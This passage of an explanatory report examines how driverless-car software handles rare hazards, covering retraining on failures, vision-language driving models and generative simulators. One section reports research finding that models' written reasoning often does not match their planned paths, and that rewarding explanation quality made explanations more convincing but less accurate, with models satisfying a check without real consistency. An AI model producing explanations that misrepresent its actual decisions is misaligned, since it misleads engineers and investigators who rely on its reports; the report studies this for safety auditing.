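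This is discouraging for a hazard that a fleet meets ten times a year. But the study compared different concepts and didn't test the effect of adding examples of a single concept. A car also doesn't need to name a rare snake to avoid it.

A later study offers some hope that networks can handle familiar objects in odd arrangements. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how often concepts appear in training predicts how well CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, handles new combinations of them. By that logic, many separate examples of police officers and green lights should help a network recognize an officer standing in front of a green light, even if the training data never show the two together. The car must also work out which one to obey, which is harder than recognizing them both.

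### What more driving data improves

The best evidence for retraining comes from driving models. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports work with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The researchers trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded examples of human driving. They first used an open-loop test, which compares the model's planned path with the path the human drove. The error fell in proportion to N^(−0.188), where N is the number of examples.

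With that exponent, doubling the data cuts the path error by 12 percent, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 200,000 times as much data. The exponent lies between the two that Mobileye's calculation used, though path error isn't the same as the rate of dangerous failures.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the model drives in a simulator and its mistakes affect what happens next. The safety score rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports more encouraging results from about 500,000 hours of driving. Performance improved steadily with the computing power used for training, including in closed-loop tests. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that larger networks gained more from large datasets in lane keeping, lane changes and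 turns. All of these measures are broad, so they can improve while the network still fails every time in a rare scene.

A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues more closely resembles retraining on failures. They picked two types of scene that their model handled badly, both involving side roads, and added examples of them while keeping the total at 2 million. Doubling these examples cut the path error in those scenes by 10 to 17 percent, and quadrupling them cut it by 23 to 33 percent. This took only hundreds or thousands of extra recordings. By their formula, doubling the whole dataset would reduce the average error by 12 percent, so for these scenes a few thousand well-chosen examples did about as much as 2 million ordinary ones.

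That is a strong argument for looking for a network's weak spots, as Mobileye does. But about two-thirds of the error remained after quadrupling, the test was open-loop, and the gains were in the types of scene that the researchers had added. They report separately that models trained on enough data could combine familiar elements to handle new scenes and actions. This suggests that general training carries over to scenes outside the training data, but it doesn't show that a targeted fix does.

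In *ContinualDrive*, one update to PlanTF raised the average score by 0.23 across the 48 scenes outside the group it targeted. Most of this gain seems to have been recovery from damage by earlier updates, since the final version still scored below the original. So there is fairly good evidence that a targeted fix improves the scenes added to training, but little evidence that it improves others.

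### Safeguards and their gaps

The most common protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) greatly reduced forgetting in a fast object detector by combining replay with distillation, which trains the new version of a network to match the old version's outputs. Replay also kept Diffusion Planner's score from collapsing in the main run.

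But replay protects only the scenes engineers store, and storing them all is expensive. Li, Mao and colleagues kept an eighth group of scenes out of the retraining. Even with replay, Diffusion Planner's path error in that group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 meters. More than half of the increase came with the first update, before replay began, and part of that early rise may be due to a change in how the researchers handled the model's weights.

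Regression tests rerun scenes that the old software handled correctly, to check that the new version still does. They can't catch a failure in a scene that isn't in the test set, which may be why Waymo's school-bus fault wasn't caught. An average score can also hide new failures when other results improve. Across 12 series of updates, the planner PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117 in scenes from groups it had already learned, so the total hardly changed.

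Rejecting every update that fails a scene the old version passed would block nearly every release, including good ones, because two training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Six of the 12 final PlanTF versions would have passed an open-loop check, but all six drove worse than the original in simulation.

Engineers can also hold back some variants of the failure and test the network on those. This catches memorization but misses any shortcut that the training and test scenes share. If every closure in both sets has an arrow board, a network that looks only for arrow boards will pass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly criticizes research on shortcuts for mostly confirming that networks avoid the ones people already know about.

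Changing one cue at a time may not reveal the problem either. In Alavi's test with eight shortcuts, the other seven usually outweighed the one that changed, so the network's answer stayed the same. Checking only for changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs.

### An experiment that separates memorizing from learning

To find out what a network learned from a failure, researchers need test scenes in which memorizing, a shortcut and the real lesson lead to different behavior. For a car that drove into a coned-off lane, the tests could look like this:

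| Test scene | If it memorized the examples | If it learned "arrow board means closed" | If it learned the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original closure, recorded again | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| A closure elsewhere, with an arrow board | Drives in | Stays out | Stays out |
| A lane closed by barrels or flares, with no arrow board | Drives in | Drives in | Stays out |
| An open lane beside a parked truck with an arrow board | Drives on | Stops needlessly | Drives on |

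The last row is needed because a network that brakes for anything orange would pass the first three. Someone other than the engineers making the fix should choose the scenes. The car should drive through them in closed loop, because a small error in the planned path may or may not take it into the closed lane.

The researchers would then train two versions of the network from the same starting point. One would get the failure examples and the other an equal number of ordinary scenes, to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of extra training. They would train each version with several random seeds and test it on a large set of old scenes to measure forgetting. By the rule of three, a network would have to pass about 300 test scenes of each kind without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate on that kind is below 1 percent.

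A simple measure of how far the lesson spreads is:

transfer = (drop in failure rate on variants left out of training) / (drop in failure rate on variants included in training)

Suppose retraining on failures at coned-off lanes cuts the failure rate there from 80 to 10 percent, and the rate at lanes closed by barrels or flares from 80 to 66 percent. Transfer is the second drop divided by the first, so here it is 14/70, or 0.2. A value near 1 would mean that one fix covers many related hazards. If the tail of rare hazards is heavy, fixing failures one by one can work only if transfer is that high.

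Researchers could also run the experiment twice more with the same number of examples, drawn first from five closures and then from 500. If transfer rises sharply with the variety of closures, a company should wait to retrain until it has collected or generated many versions of a failure. If transfer stays low even with 500 closures, more examples of coned-off lanes won't teach the network what a closed lane is.

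## Do vision-language models bring usable common sense to driving?

A driving network may never learn what a closed lane is from recordings of cones, but driving manuals and news reports explain it. A vision-language model has trained on much of the world's text and images, which almost certainly include more kinds of fire, flood and raised hand than any fleet of cars has encountered. If a car could use that knowledge, its developer wouldn't have to wait for it to fail at each hazard. A heavy tail of rare hazards calls for wide coverage, and a single general fact, such as that floodwater can hide a missing road, would cover thousands of scenes that nobody has listed.

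In promoting its Alpamayo driving models, the chipmaker NVIDIA argues that rare hazards require a model that can reason about cause and effect when a situation falls outside its training. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has announced "the ChatGPT moment for physical AI". But general knowledge helps a car only if it can affect the steering in time and is in a form that the rest of the software can use.

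### From camera image to path

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that also outputs driving actions or a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper, describes how one works:

1. An encoder divides each camera image into small squares and converts them into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model processes much as it processes words. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
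2. The language model combines these with tokens for the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation. It might write that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A smaller network, the decoder, produces a path for the next six seconds or so, as an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second.

The decoder starts from random numbers and corrects them over several rounds:

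new plan = old plan + δ · v(old plan, o, r)

Here o is what the car has observed, r is the written reasoning, v is the correction the decoder outputs, and δ is the step size, usually a tenth. The decoder receives both o and r, but the formula doesn't require v to depend on r.

A language model could also write out the path itself, token by token. NVIDIA compared the two methods and found that 44 percent of the paths written this way kept acceleration comfortable, against 97 percent of the decoder's paths. Hu and colleagues describe other options, such as having the model score a set of ready-made paths and pick the best.

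Driving video doesn't come with explanations of the driver's decisions, so NVIDIA had to add them. Its researchers complain that earlier collections were full of vague advice to "be cautious", irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and causes that appeared only later in the video. For each of their own 700,000 video segments, they identified the moment of decision and labeled the decision using a fixed list of options, such as yielding or changing lanes. The explanation could mention only what was visible from the car by that moment.

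### Three ways to connect language to driving

Waymo runs its fast sensor component and its slower vision-language model side by side. The vision-language model was trained using Google's Gemini and works from camera images. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, so a signal from the language model about a burning vehicle can change the path even when the fast component detects a clear lane.

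Waymo's August 2026 post describes these signals as hints but has no figures on how often they change what a car does. It isn't clear whether the car in the Austin crash received a hint about the officer before it moved off.

Alpamayo has a single chain instead, in which the model writes its reasoning and then produces the path.

The third design, TOKEN, gives the language model a list of objects instead of raw pixels. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with an ordinary driving network that has already learned to detect and track objects. Each object becomes one token that encodes its position, size, category and likely motion, and each lane or crossing gets a token too. The language model then identifies the objects that matter, chooses a maneuver and writes six points along a path for the next three seconds.

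| | Waymo | Alpamayo-R1 | TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the language model receives | Camera images | Camera images and the car's recent motion | Tokens for objects and lanes |
| What it contributes | Hints | Written reasoning | The important objects, a maneuver and the path |
| What produces the path | A decoder that also receives fused sensor data | A decoder that also receives the image features | The language model |

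Language models classify objects much more accurately when each object has its own token than when the scene is a dense grid of features. Tian and colleagues gave the same model features from the same network in both forms, and it classified 92 percent of objects correctly with object tokens and 68 percent with the grid. A general video model with the same training classified 28 percent correctly.

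However, the language model can't reason about anything the detector misses. Tian and colleagues show a case in which the detector missed the critical object and TOKEN chose the wrong behavior. This design can reduce interpretation failures but not detection failures. It may also have the problem of the missing "on fire" field. The object tokens come from training on boxes, categories and motion, so a burning vehicle could well reach the language model as just a stationary vehicle.

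### Results on rare scenes

Tian and colleagues tested TOKEN on rare maneuvers in nuScenes, a dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. They report 27 percent lower path error and 39 percent fewer collisions than existing systems. Around construction sites, TOKEN's collision rate was 2.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the driving network that supplies its tokens. On ordinary scenes TOKEN did no better than that network, which suggests that the language model helped mainly where driving data were scarce.

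TOKEN also learned quickly. Its training data had no three-point turns, and it handled them badly at first, with an average path error of 1.18 meters. After the researchers added 40 artificial examples, the error fell to 0.73 meters and the collisions in those scenes disappeared. This is encouraging for efforts to fix failures with a few examples. But the other rare maneuvers tested were overtaking parked cars and setting off again after a full stop, which are rare in the dataset but familiar to drivers. The results therefore provide little evidence of whether the model would respond well near a fire.

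*Alpamayo-R1* compares versions of one model trained on the same driving scenes with and without explanations. The explanations cut the path error by about 12 percent in difficult scenes, from 0.99 to 0.87 meters, and by about 5 percent in ordinary ones. A version that named its maneuver without giving a cause reduced the error in difficult scenes to 0.93 meters, so about half of the gain there didn't depend on causal reasoning. All of these errors are for the best of six proposed paths, but a car can follow only one.

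NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 difficult scenes it had reconstructed from recordings. The version with reasoning left the road in 11 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for the version without it. Close encounters with other road users occurred in 3 percent of scenes with reasoning and 4 percent without, but each figure is uncertain by two or three points, so that difference could easily be chance.

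The latest model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters (internal weights) and can use seven cameras, while the experiments in the 2025 paper used two. NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 meters on 1,434 challenging samples. We can't tell whether the new model is more accurate than the older one, which had an error of 0.87 meters, because the test scenes were different.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. One reasons about the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as "decelerate rapidly and cautiously make a slight right adjustment before stopping". The other plans the path from the instruction and the camera image, but doesn't receive the reasoning. The split is partly meant to protect general knowledge, which language models tend to lose when they are trained to drive, by keeping the reasoning model's job close to what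 it originally learned to do.

SteerVLA scored 90.7 out of 100 on a benchmark of 220 simulated drives, 4.8 points above the best earlier system. On 11 kinds of rare scenario, including blocked junctions and accidents, it led by 8 points. Splitting the work accounted for 2.9 points of the overall gain, and the more detailed instructions and reasoning added the other 1.9. However, SteerVLA learned to drive in the same simulator used for the test. On recorded real-world driving from nuScenes, it did only about as well as existing methods.

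Waymo has published a benchmark, WOD-E2E, with real scenes from 12 US cities, including construction zones, debris and special vehicles. A system plans the next five seconds of driving, and its score depends on how closely the plan resembles paths that human raters have graded. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge for such systems.

Another large collection is nuReasoning (2026), from the driverless-car company Motional. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has 3.8 million annotated frames. Its questions cover where things are, what the car should do and what would happen if it acted differently. The last kind is closest to the comparison the Austin car needed to make between going and waiting. Bao and colleagues point out that nuReasoning links objects to places in the image in its questions about position,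 but doesn't keep those links when it moves on to the driving decision.

### Do the models do what they write?

All of these designs assume that good reasoning leads to good driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tests this assumption directly. A team led from Karlsruhe, Germany, spent two years recording KITScenes LongTail, which contains 1,000 nine-second scenes with road closures, accidents, bad weather and fast overtaking. They ran ten models on the 400 test scenes. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but then planned a path straight ahead at the same speed.

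To measure how often this happens, the researchers compared the words with the path:

1. The model states how it will steer and accelerate during the next three seconds and during the two seconds after that, which makes four actions.
2. A small language network turns each statement into a list of numbers, z, that represents its meaning.
3. The program compares z with a reference list μ for every possible action, such as "brake" or "steer left", and picks the closest match.
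4. Simple rules work out which actions the planned path actually contains.
5. The coherence score is the share of the four stated actions that match the path.

Step 3 amounts to choosing the action c with the highest cos(z, μ(c)). The cosine is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. The researchers tested the method on reworded descriptions in English, Spanish and Chinese, and it recognized about 95 percent of them, so most of the mismatches are probably real.

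They also scored each path from 0 to 10. A path like the human expert's scores up to 10. The right maneuver at the wrong speed scores at most 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction scores at most 4. A crash scores 0. In a further test, they replaced each model's path with one built from its stated actions, using a simple formula for how a car moves. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

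| Model | Scenes in which all four actions matched | Score of the model's own path | Score of the path built from its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Matching all four actions is a strict test, because a model that carries out 77 percent of its stated actions, as OneVL did, would match all four in only about 35 percent of scenes if its mistakes were independent. Even so, Alpamayo 2 carried out just 56 percent of its stated actions, which is too low to say that its driving follows its reasoning.

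For eight of the ten models, the path built from the words scored higher than the model's own path. The researchers conclude that these models are good planners with bad decoders, which is probably right for AutoVLA and OneVL, two driving models that improved clearly. But the other six are general or robotics models with no decoder for driving paths, so they had to write out coordinates. It isn't surprising that they are better at choosing "brake" than at listing positions to the nearest meter. For GPT-5.6 Luna and one other model, the improvement was no larger than the variation between runs.

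The Alpamayo models, the best drivers in the test, did worse when they had to follow their own words. The researchers suggest that the models' reasoning may be poorer than their driving. The method may also be partly to blame, because a few words can't describe a path precisely. When the researchers used the same formula to convert the human expert's own actions into paths, those paths scored only 5.93 out of 10. A model that already drives fairly well has little to gain from such a coarse translation and may lose some precision.

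None of the models did well in absolute terms. The researchers interpret average scores around 4 as safe driving that ignores the instruction. That interpretation may be too generous, since the median for most of the driving models was exactly 3.5, the score for a path that resembles none of the references. Such a path could be harmless or could break a traffic law.

### Driving without the words

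Three of the four driving models that reason scored higher on KITScenes LongTail than most or all of the three that don't, and the two Alpamayo models were well ahead. The written reasoning does not seem to explain the better driving, because hiding it from the decoder, or stopping the model from producing it, changed the scores only slightly and mostly for the better. Alpamayo 1.5 rose from 4.69 to 4.81, Alpamayo 2 from 5.06 to 5.10 and AutoVLA from 3.13 to 3.30. Only OneVL got worse, by 0.06.

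Another test made the Alpamayo models write more and more randomly until their reasoning was nonsense, but their paths remained largely sensible. This is probably because the decoder also receives the image features, and it seems to have learned to plan from those and mostly ignore the text. OneVL plans from internal tokens, and a separate part of the network writes the explanation, which doesn't feed into the path at all.

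This result and NVIDIA's finding that explanations cut the path error by 12 percent can both be true. NVIDIA compared models trained with and without explanations, while the Karlsruhe team removed the explanations only when the model was driving. Learning to explain may help a model pick out what matters in a scene, even if it doesn't use the explanation afterwards. If so, a company could train its model on explanations and save time by skipping them when the car is driving.

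NVIDIA knew that a model's stated reasoning may not match its driving. After ordinary training, the reasoning in *Alpamayo-R1* agreed with the car's path 62 percent of the time. The team then rewarded the model for better reasoning, which a larger AI model graded from 0 to 5. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but agreement with the path fell to 53 percent. The explanations had become more convincing but less accurate about the car's behavior. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 85 percent, and a further reward for safe paths cut close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 percent.

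The later Alpamayo models scored far below 85 percent in Karlsruhe. The two tests used different models, roads and definitions of a match, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But NVIDIA measured agreement using the same kind of check it had used as a reward, and a model can learn to satisfy that check without becoming consistent in general. Agreement also didn't improve between Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, although the driving did.

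The Karlsruhe researchers think that written reasoning is still a better basis for auditing a car than people assume, because it often describes a better action than the one the car took. That helps an engineer check whether the model understood the scene, but it is much less useful to an investigator who wants to know why the car drove into a closed lane. If the model outputs "lane closed, slowing down" and the car keeps its speed, the text at most rules out that the model missed the closure, and it could mislead anyone who treats it as a record of the car's decision.

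### Speed and distance

SteerVLA needs 2.5 seconds to produce a plan, which supports Waymo's warning that vision-language models are too slow to control a car on their own. At 65 mph, a car travels about 73 meters in that time. The delay didn't affect SteerVLA's scores because the simulator could pause until each plan was ready.

Some designs are faster. *Alpamayo-R1* reports road tests in which the whole process took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 3 meters. But better reasoning has tended to require larger models. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA now labels "Nano". Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* reports that the company intends to use the models to train smaller ones, not to run them in cars.

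Waymo trains small models from large ones in the same way and says they keep the larger models' performance. It is still unclear which knowledge about rare hazards the small models retain. A small model that imitates a large one on ordinary traffic can match it almost perfectly there without learning how to respond to a flood, so the training has to include scenes that require the rarer knowledge.

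With Waymo's pairing of fast and slow components, the car doesn't have to wait for the slow one, but a late hint is useful for only some hazards. A car that sees smoke 200 meters ahead at 30 mph has about 15 seconds to act on a hint. If an officer steps out and raises a hand 20 meters ahead at the same speed, the car has a second and a half, and the fast component has to respond correctly without the slow one's help.

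Spatial judgment, which Waymo also finds lacking, has improved in the newest driving models. On KITScenes LongTail, the average path error was 3.3 meters for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2.5 meters for Alpamayo 2. The general-purpose models averaged between 4.0 and 8.4 meters, more than the width of a US freeway lane (about 3.7 meters). They were at a disadvantage because they received a single image from the front camera, while the driving models had views from all around the car. The usual remedy is to leave distances to other parts of the system, as Waymo does with lidar and radar and TOKEN does with its detector. That works well as long as the language model doesn't have to locate the hazard precisely.

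### Invented details and unused images

Language models sometimes state things that aren't true. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate", and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button. NVIDIA found that after ordinary training, its model could give causes that weren't in the scene or miss real ones. In one case it described normal traffic while approaching construction barriers. After extra training in which its reasoning was graded, it mentioned the barriers and moved right. The average grade of 4.5 out of 5 shows that such errors became less common, but the grader was also an AI model, and it compared each answer with a reference explanation, which a car on the road doesn't have.

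A model may also answer from patterns in language and barely use the image. When asked about a junction, for example, it may mention yielding to pedestrians whether or not there are any. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) raised this problem, and Bao and colleagues designed AnchorReasoning to reduce it. They took scenes from WOD-E2E and had people with driving experience mark as many as five things in each frame that should affect the car's decision. A model trained on these data has to point to each thing in the image before it explains what the thing means and plans a path.

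Bao and colleagues tried this with eight models, including two from the Alpamayo family. On average, the rater-based score rose by about 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, and the models took 0.32 seconds less per frame because they wrote less about irrelevant objects. Pointing at the evidence seems to improve both accuracy and speed. People chose the objects, but other AI models wrote most of the explanations of what the objects mean, so those models' mistakes about unusual scenes could end up in the training data.

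A model that points to an officer may still plan a path that ignores the officer. Its words can fail to match the image, which AnchorReasoning helps with, or its path can fail to match its words, which is where the Karlsruhe team found the widest gap. Developers need to test each link separately, for instance by removing the officer from the image to see whether the words change, and then changing the words to see whether the path changes.

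Until both links are dependable, the safest use of a language model is to let it make the car more cautious but never less. The car might then detour around a fire that isn't there, but if the model missed a real one, the car would be no worse off than without the model. This approach would have suited the flooded road in San Antonio, where the car should have stopped. It wouldn't help when an officer waves the car through a red light, because the model would have to clear the car to go, and a mistake could send it into cross traffic.

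## Can simulated worlds supply the missing experience?

In a simulator, a car can learn hand signals by making mistakes that would send it into cross traffic on a real road. If the simulator can generate rare events on demand, a developer also doesn't have to wait for its fleet to encounter them, which can take a long time. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in the US a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles, and 0.064 percent of crashes involve hitting a tree. At those rates, a car hits a tree about once every 840 million miles, roughly three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

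Simulation would help most if the tail of rare hazards is heavy. In the imaginary world B, which has a million types of hazard, a fleet driving five million miles a week would need more than 500 years to encounter every type. A simulator can produce the rarest type as easily as the most common one, but a generated scene is useful only if someone requests it and it behaves enough like a real one.

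### From a general video model to a simulated drive

The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that learned from videos and generates photorealistic scenes a user can move through. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce the data its cars would record, including lidar, which ordinary videos lack.

Engineers can control it in three ways. To recreate the Austin junction, they could use the layout controls to place the officer, the traffic and the large obstruction. They could then use a text prompt to move the scene to a rainy night, and driving inputs to test what happens if the car waits instead of moving off. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that shows what its own sensors would have recorded.

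*X-World 1.6* (2026), a paper on a similar simulator, describes how the driving software and the world model take turns:

1. The driving software receives generated camera images and plans an action.
2. The simulator calculates where that action would take the car.
3. The world model generates what the sensors would record from the new position.
4. The driving software receives these images and plans again.

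Step 3 can be written as:

next view = G(earlier views, new position, scene instructions)

G is the world model. The test is closed-loop because the new position depends on what the car just did, so the car's choices affect everything it meets afterwards.

A recording doesn't respond to the car's decisions. If engineers replay the Austin drive to a new version of the software and it decides to wait at the line, the recorded images still move into the junction, so nobody learns whether the car would have kept waiting. Replay also doesn't show the later effects of small mistakes. A car that drifts slightly in one second starts the next from a worse position, and *ZYT-World* (2026) points out that open-loop measures can't capture errors that build up this way.

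UniAD and VAD, two well-known research planners that plan a path from camera images, do well in open-loop tests. But *LaWanle* (2026) cites closed-loop tests in which UniAD collided in 89 percent of the runs and VAD in 93 percent. The tests were modeled on European crash-safety trials, in which the car meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

Some older simulators rebuild a 3D scene from a recorded drive so that a simulated car can move around in it. Waymo says such scenes break down visually when the car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded what was there. A generative model fills in the missing views, which makes the simulator much more flexible, but those views are guesses.

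Wayve, a British driving-software company, has a comparable system called GAIA-3. According to *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, and learned from ten times as much data. It can generate dangerous what-if scenes, show a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it, and change a scene's appearance to test whether the driving changes too. Wayve says early studies show that results in GAIA-3 closely match real driving, but James gives no figures. The company is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to check whether such simulators are good enough for safety tests.

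Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation either, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted. Research papers provide more evidence.

### Retraining on generated versions of past failures

The most direct test of generated scenes as a fix comes from Westlake University and the carmaker Li Auto. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectAD*, automated the whole repair:

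1. They run a planner on recorded scenes and count a failure whenever its planned path would hit something.
2. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at the camera images with the planned path drawn on them. It decides whether the cause lies in the foreground, the background or the weather, and then describes the cause in words.
3. The model turns the cause into a request for data, such as "dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings".
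4. It searches the training data for scenes that fit the request and takes their descriptions and road layouts.
5. A video generator called DriveSora produces new six-camera videos from these. The layout already specifies where every vehicle is, so nobody has to label the videos by hand.
6. The researchers retrain the planner on the old and new scenes together and start again.

They report that this corrected 62.5 percent of failures on the nuScenes dataset and 49.8 percent on a much larger private dataset. For UniAD, the share of planned paths that would end in a collision fell from 0.31 to 0.19 percent. The choice of scenes was essential, since the collision rate stayed at 0.31 percent when the researchers generated scenes without analyzing the failures first.

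That is a good result for targeted repair, but some of the headline figures don't hold up well. An extended version, *CorrectAD* (2025), lists UniAD's failures after each round:

| Round | Earlier failures fixed | New failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 14 |

Over three rounds, retraining fixed 16 failures and introduced eight, so the total fell by 36 percent. The 62.5 percent figure is 10/16, the share of failures that the last round left unfixed. The paper also claims a 27 percent drop in collisions on the private data, but it reports no collision rates for those data. The 27 percent drop was in average path error, from 0.85 to 0.62 meters.

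New failures also became more common with each round, much like the forgetting in other retraining experiments. The researchers call the rate manageable, and three rounds are too few to establish a trend. But a company that repeats the cycle every few weeks would need to know whether the rate levels off.

The experiment offers some evidence that a fix can carry over to other scenes. According to the paper's formal definition, the failures that guide the generator come from the training recordings, while the 22 failures in the table come from separate validation recordings. But both sets contain the same general kind of scene, and about three-quarters of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

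The gains were smaller for other planners. VAD's collision rate fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 percent, and another planner gained 0.9 points out of 100 on the NAVSIM planning benchmark. UniAD and VAD crashed in most of the closed-loop tests, so fewer collisions in their planned paths may not make them much safer when they drive.

The system's categories of "foreground", "background" and "weather" describe what is in a scene, so they don't distinguish a planner that missed a vehicle from one that detected it and misjudged what it would do. The system also counts only collisions as failures, so a case where a car illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone would never enter the repair cycle.

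### How well generated tests match real ones

A simulator can also help a company choose between software versions before releasing one. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the Chinese carmaker ran six versions of its driving software in generated scenes and compared the results with tests in real cars. The six versions ranked in the same order in the generated scenes as in the real cars, both for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one scale rewards good driving and the other counts mistakes.

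This is encouraging, but six versions is a small sample. By the usual statistical formula, a correlation of 0.84 from six points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.98. Even a correct ranking doesn't establish how risky each version is. If every version failed half as often in the simulator as on the road, the ranking would still be perfect. The comparison was also possible because late braking is common enough to measure with real cars.

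*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a planner's output on real camera frames with its output on a simulator's versions of the same frames. The endpoints of the four-second plans typically differed by 0.15 meters, and the decision to go or stop matched on 99 percent of frames. That is good enough for ordinary driving but may not be for rare hazards, because the mismatches could be concentrated in the strangest scenes.

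Training in generated worlds has less evidence behind it. *X-World 1.6* describes a complete training process in which the driving software learns from rewards inside the simulator, but the only result it reports is that the company's road testers noticed improvements.

### Scenes that nobody requests

Waymo's examples of simulated hazards include a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Someone had to think of each one, and hardly anyone would have thought to request a simulation of the backwards-towed pickup before Waymo's cars hit it.

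Developers can rely less on imagination by combining items from lists at random. Xiaomi's team started from 10,000 recorded clips and drew separately from lists of roads, traffic, weather, visibility, hazardous objects, sequences of events and responses by the car. Ten entries in each of these seven lists would give ten million combinations. This is a good way to find unexpected combinations of known things, but it can't produce a hazard that is on none of the lists.

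Waymo answers the objection better by converting dashcam videos into simulations, because someone only needs to have filmed the scene. Neither the driver nor Waymo has to know in advance that such a scene exists. The world's dashcams cover far more miles than any driverless fleet, and people tend to save and share the strangest footage. But a video of an odd crash may still leave out the part that matters, such as an officer's signal before the camera turned toward the junction.

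Scenes that look ordinary remain hard to request. An engineer who asks for "a police officer directing traffic" might get an officer who stays in full view, and the car would pass. Reproducing the Austin failure requires an officer who gives an order and then disappears behind cross traffic. To request that, an engineer must already suspect that the car might forget the order.

### Physics and people where data are scarce

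A simulator that learns from recordings has the least data on the rare scenes for which developers need it most. Xiaomi's team says that ordinary recordings contain too few collisions and emergencies, so it added crashes from conventional physics simulators and clips from other video generators. It first checked details such as reaction times and braking distances in the prompts and reviewed the videos by hand. This approach is sensible, but it means that some of the simulator's training data on crashes comes from other models.

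Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark, tests video models against footage of 66 real physical experiments, such as a ball hitting dominoes, each filmed from three angles. A model receives either the first part of a video or a single frame, along with a description, and has to generate the next five seconds. The original study found that how realistic a video looks has little to do with whether its physics is right.

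The newest follow-up, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), corrected unclear descriptions and removed irrelevant movements from the scoring. A score of 100 now means a generated video matches the recording as closely as a repeat of the real experiment does. The best of six models, Grok Imagine Video, scored about 35. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-N, a world model intended for machines that act in the physical world, scored 29, and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 27.

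These scores may be too harsh, because the benchmark compares each video with one outcome and penalizes others that are physically possible. But other tests also found poor physical consistency. *Principia* (2026) used more than 500 real scenes, and no model scored above 0.42, although the models score around 0.8 on standard tests of visual quality. Larger networks were no more physically consistent than smaller ones. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measured positions and angles in videos from eight models and found that smooth, coherent motion often failed explicit physical tests.

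Driving simulators have an advantage over these general models because they don't have to leave all the physics to a video network. *X-World 1.6* describes a loop in which the simulator calculates the car's own movement separately. Waymo similarly combines generated sensor data with a structured description of where everything is. This should prevent many gross errors, such as a truck passing through a wall.

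The simulator helps less with the flooded cul-de-sac. It can render convincing water, but for training it must also determine whether the car would make it through, which depends on the depth, the current and whether the road underneath is still there. If the simulator wrongly lets the car drive through safely, training will reward the same mistake that a real Waymo car made in San Antonio. Waymo also has to predict how floodwater appears in lidar data, and its fleet has probably recorded little of it.

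People are even harder to simulate. Lou Tiancheng, technology chief of the Chinese driverless-taxi company Pony.ai, argues in KrASIA that a useful simulator must get at least three things right: the goals it rewards, how the scene moves, and how other road users react to the car. Lou's example of the third is an unprotected left turn, in which an oncoming driver may slow down or speed up depending on what the car does. Without realistic reactions, the software learns to drive in an incomplete version of the world.

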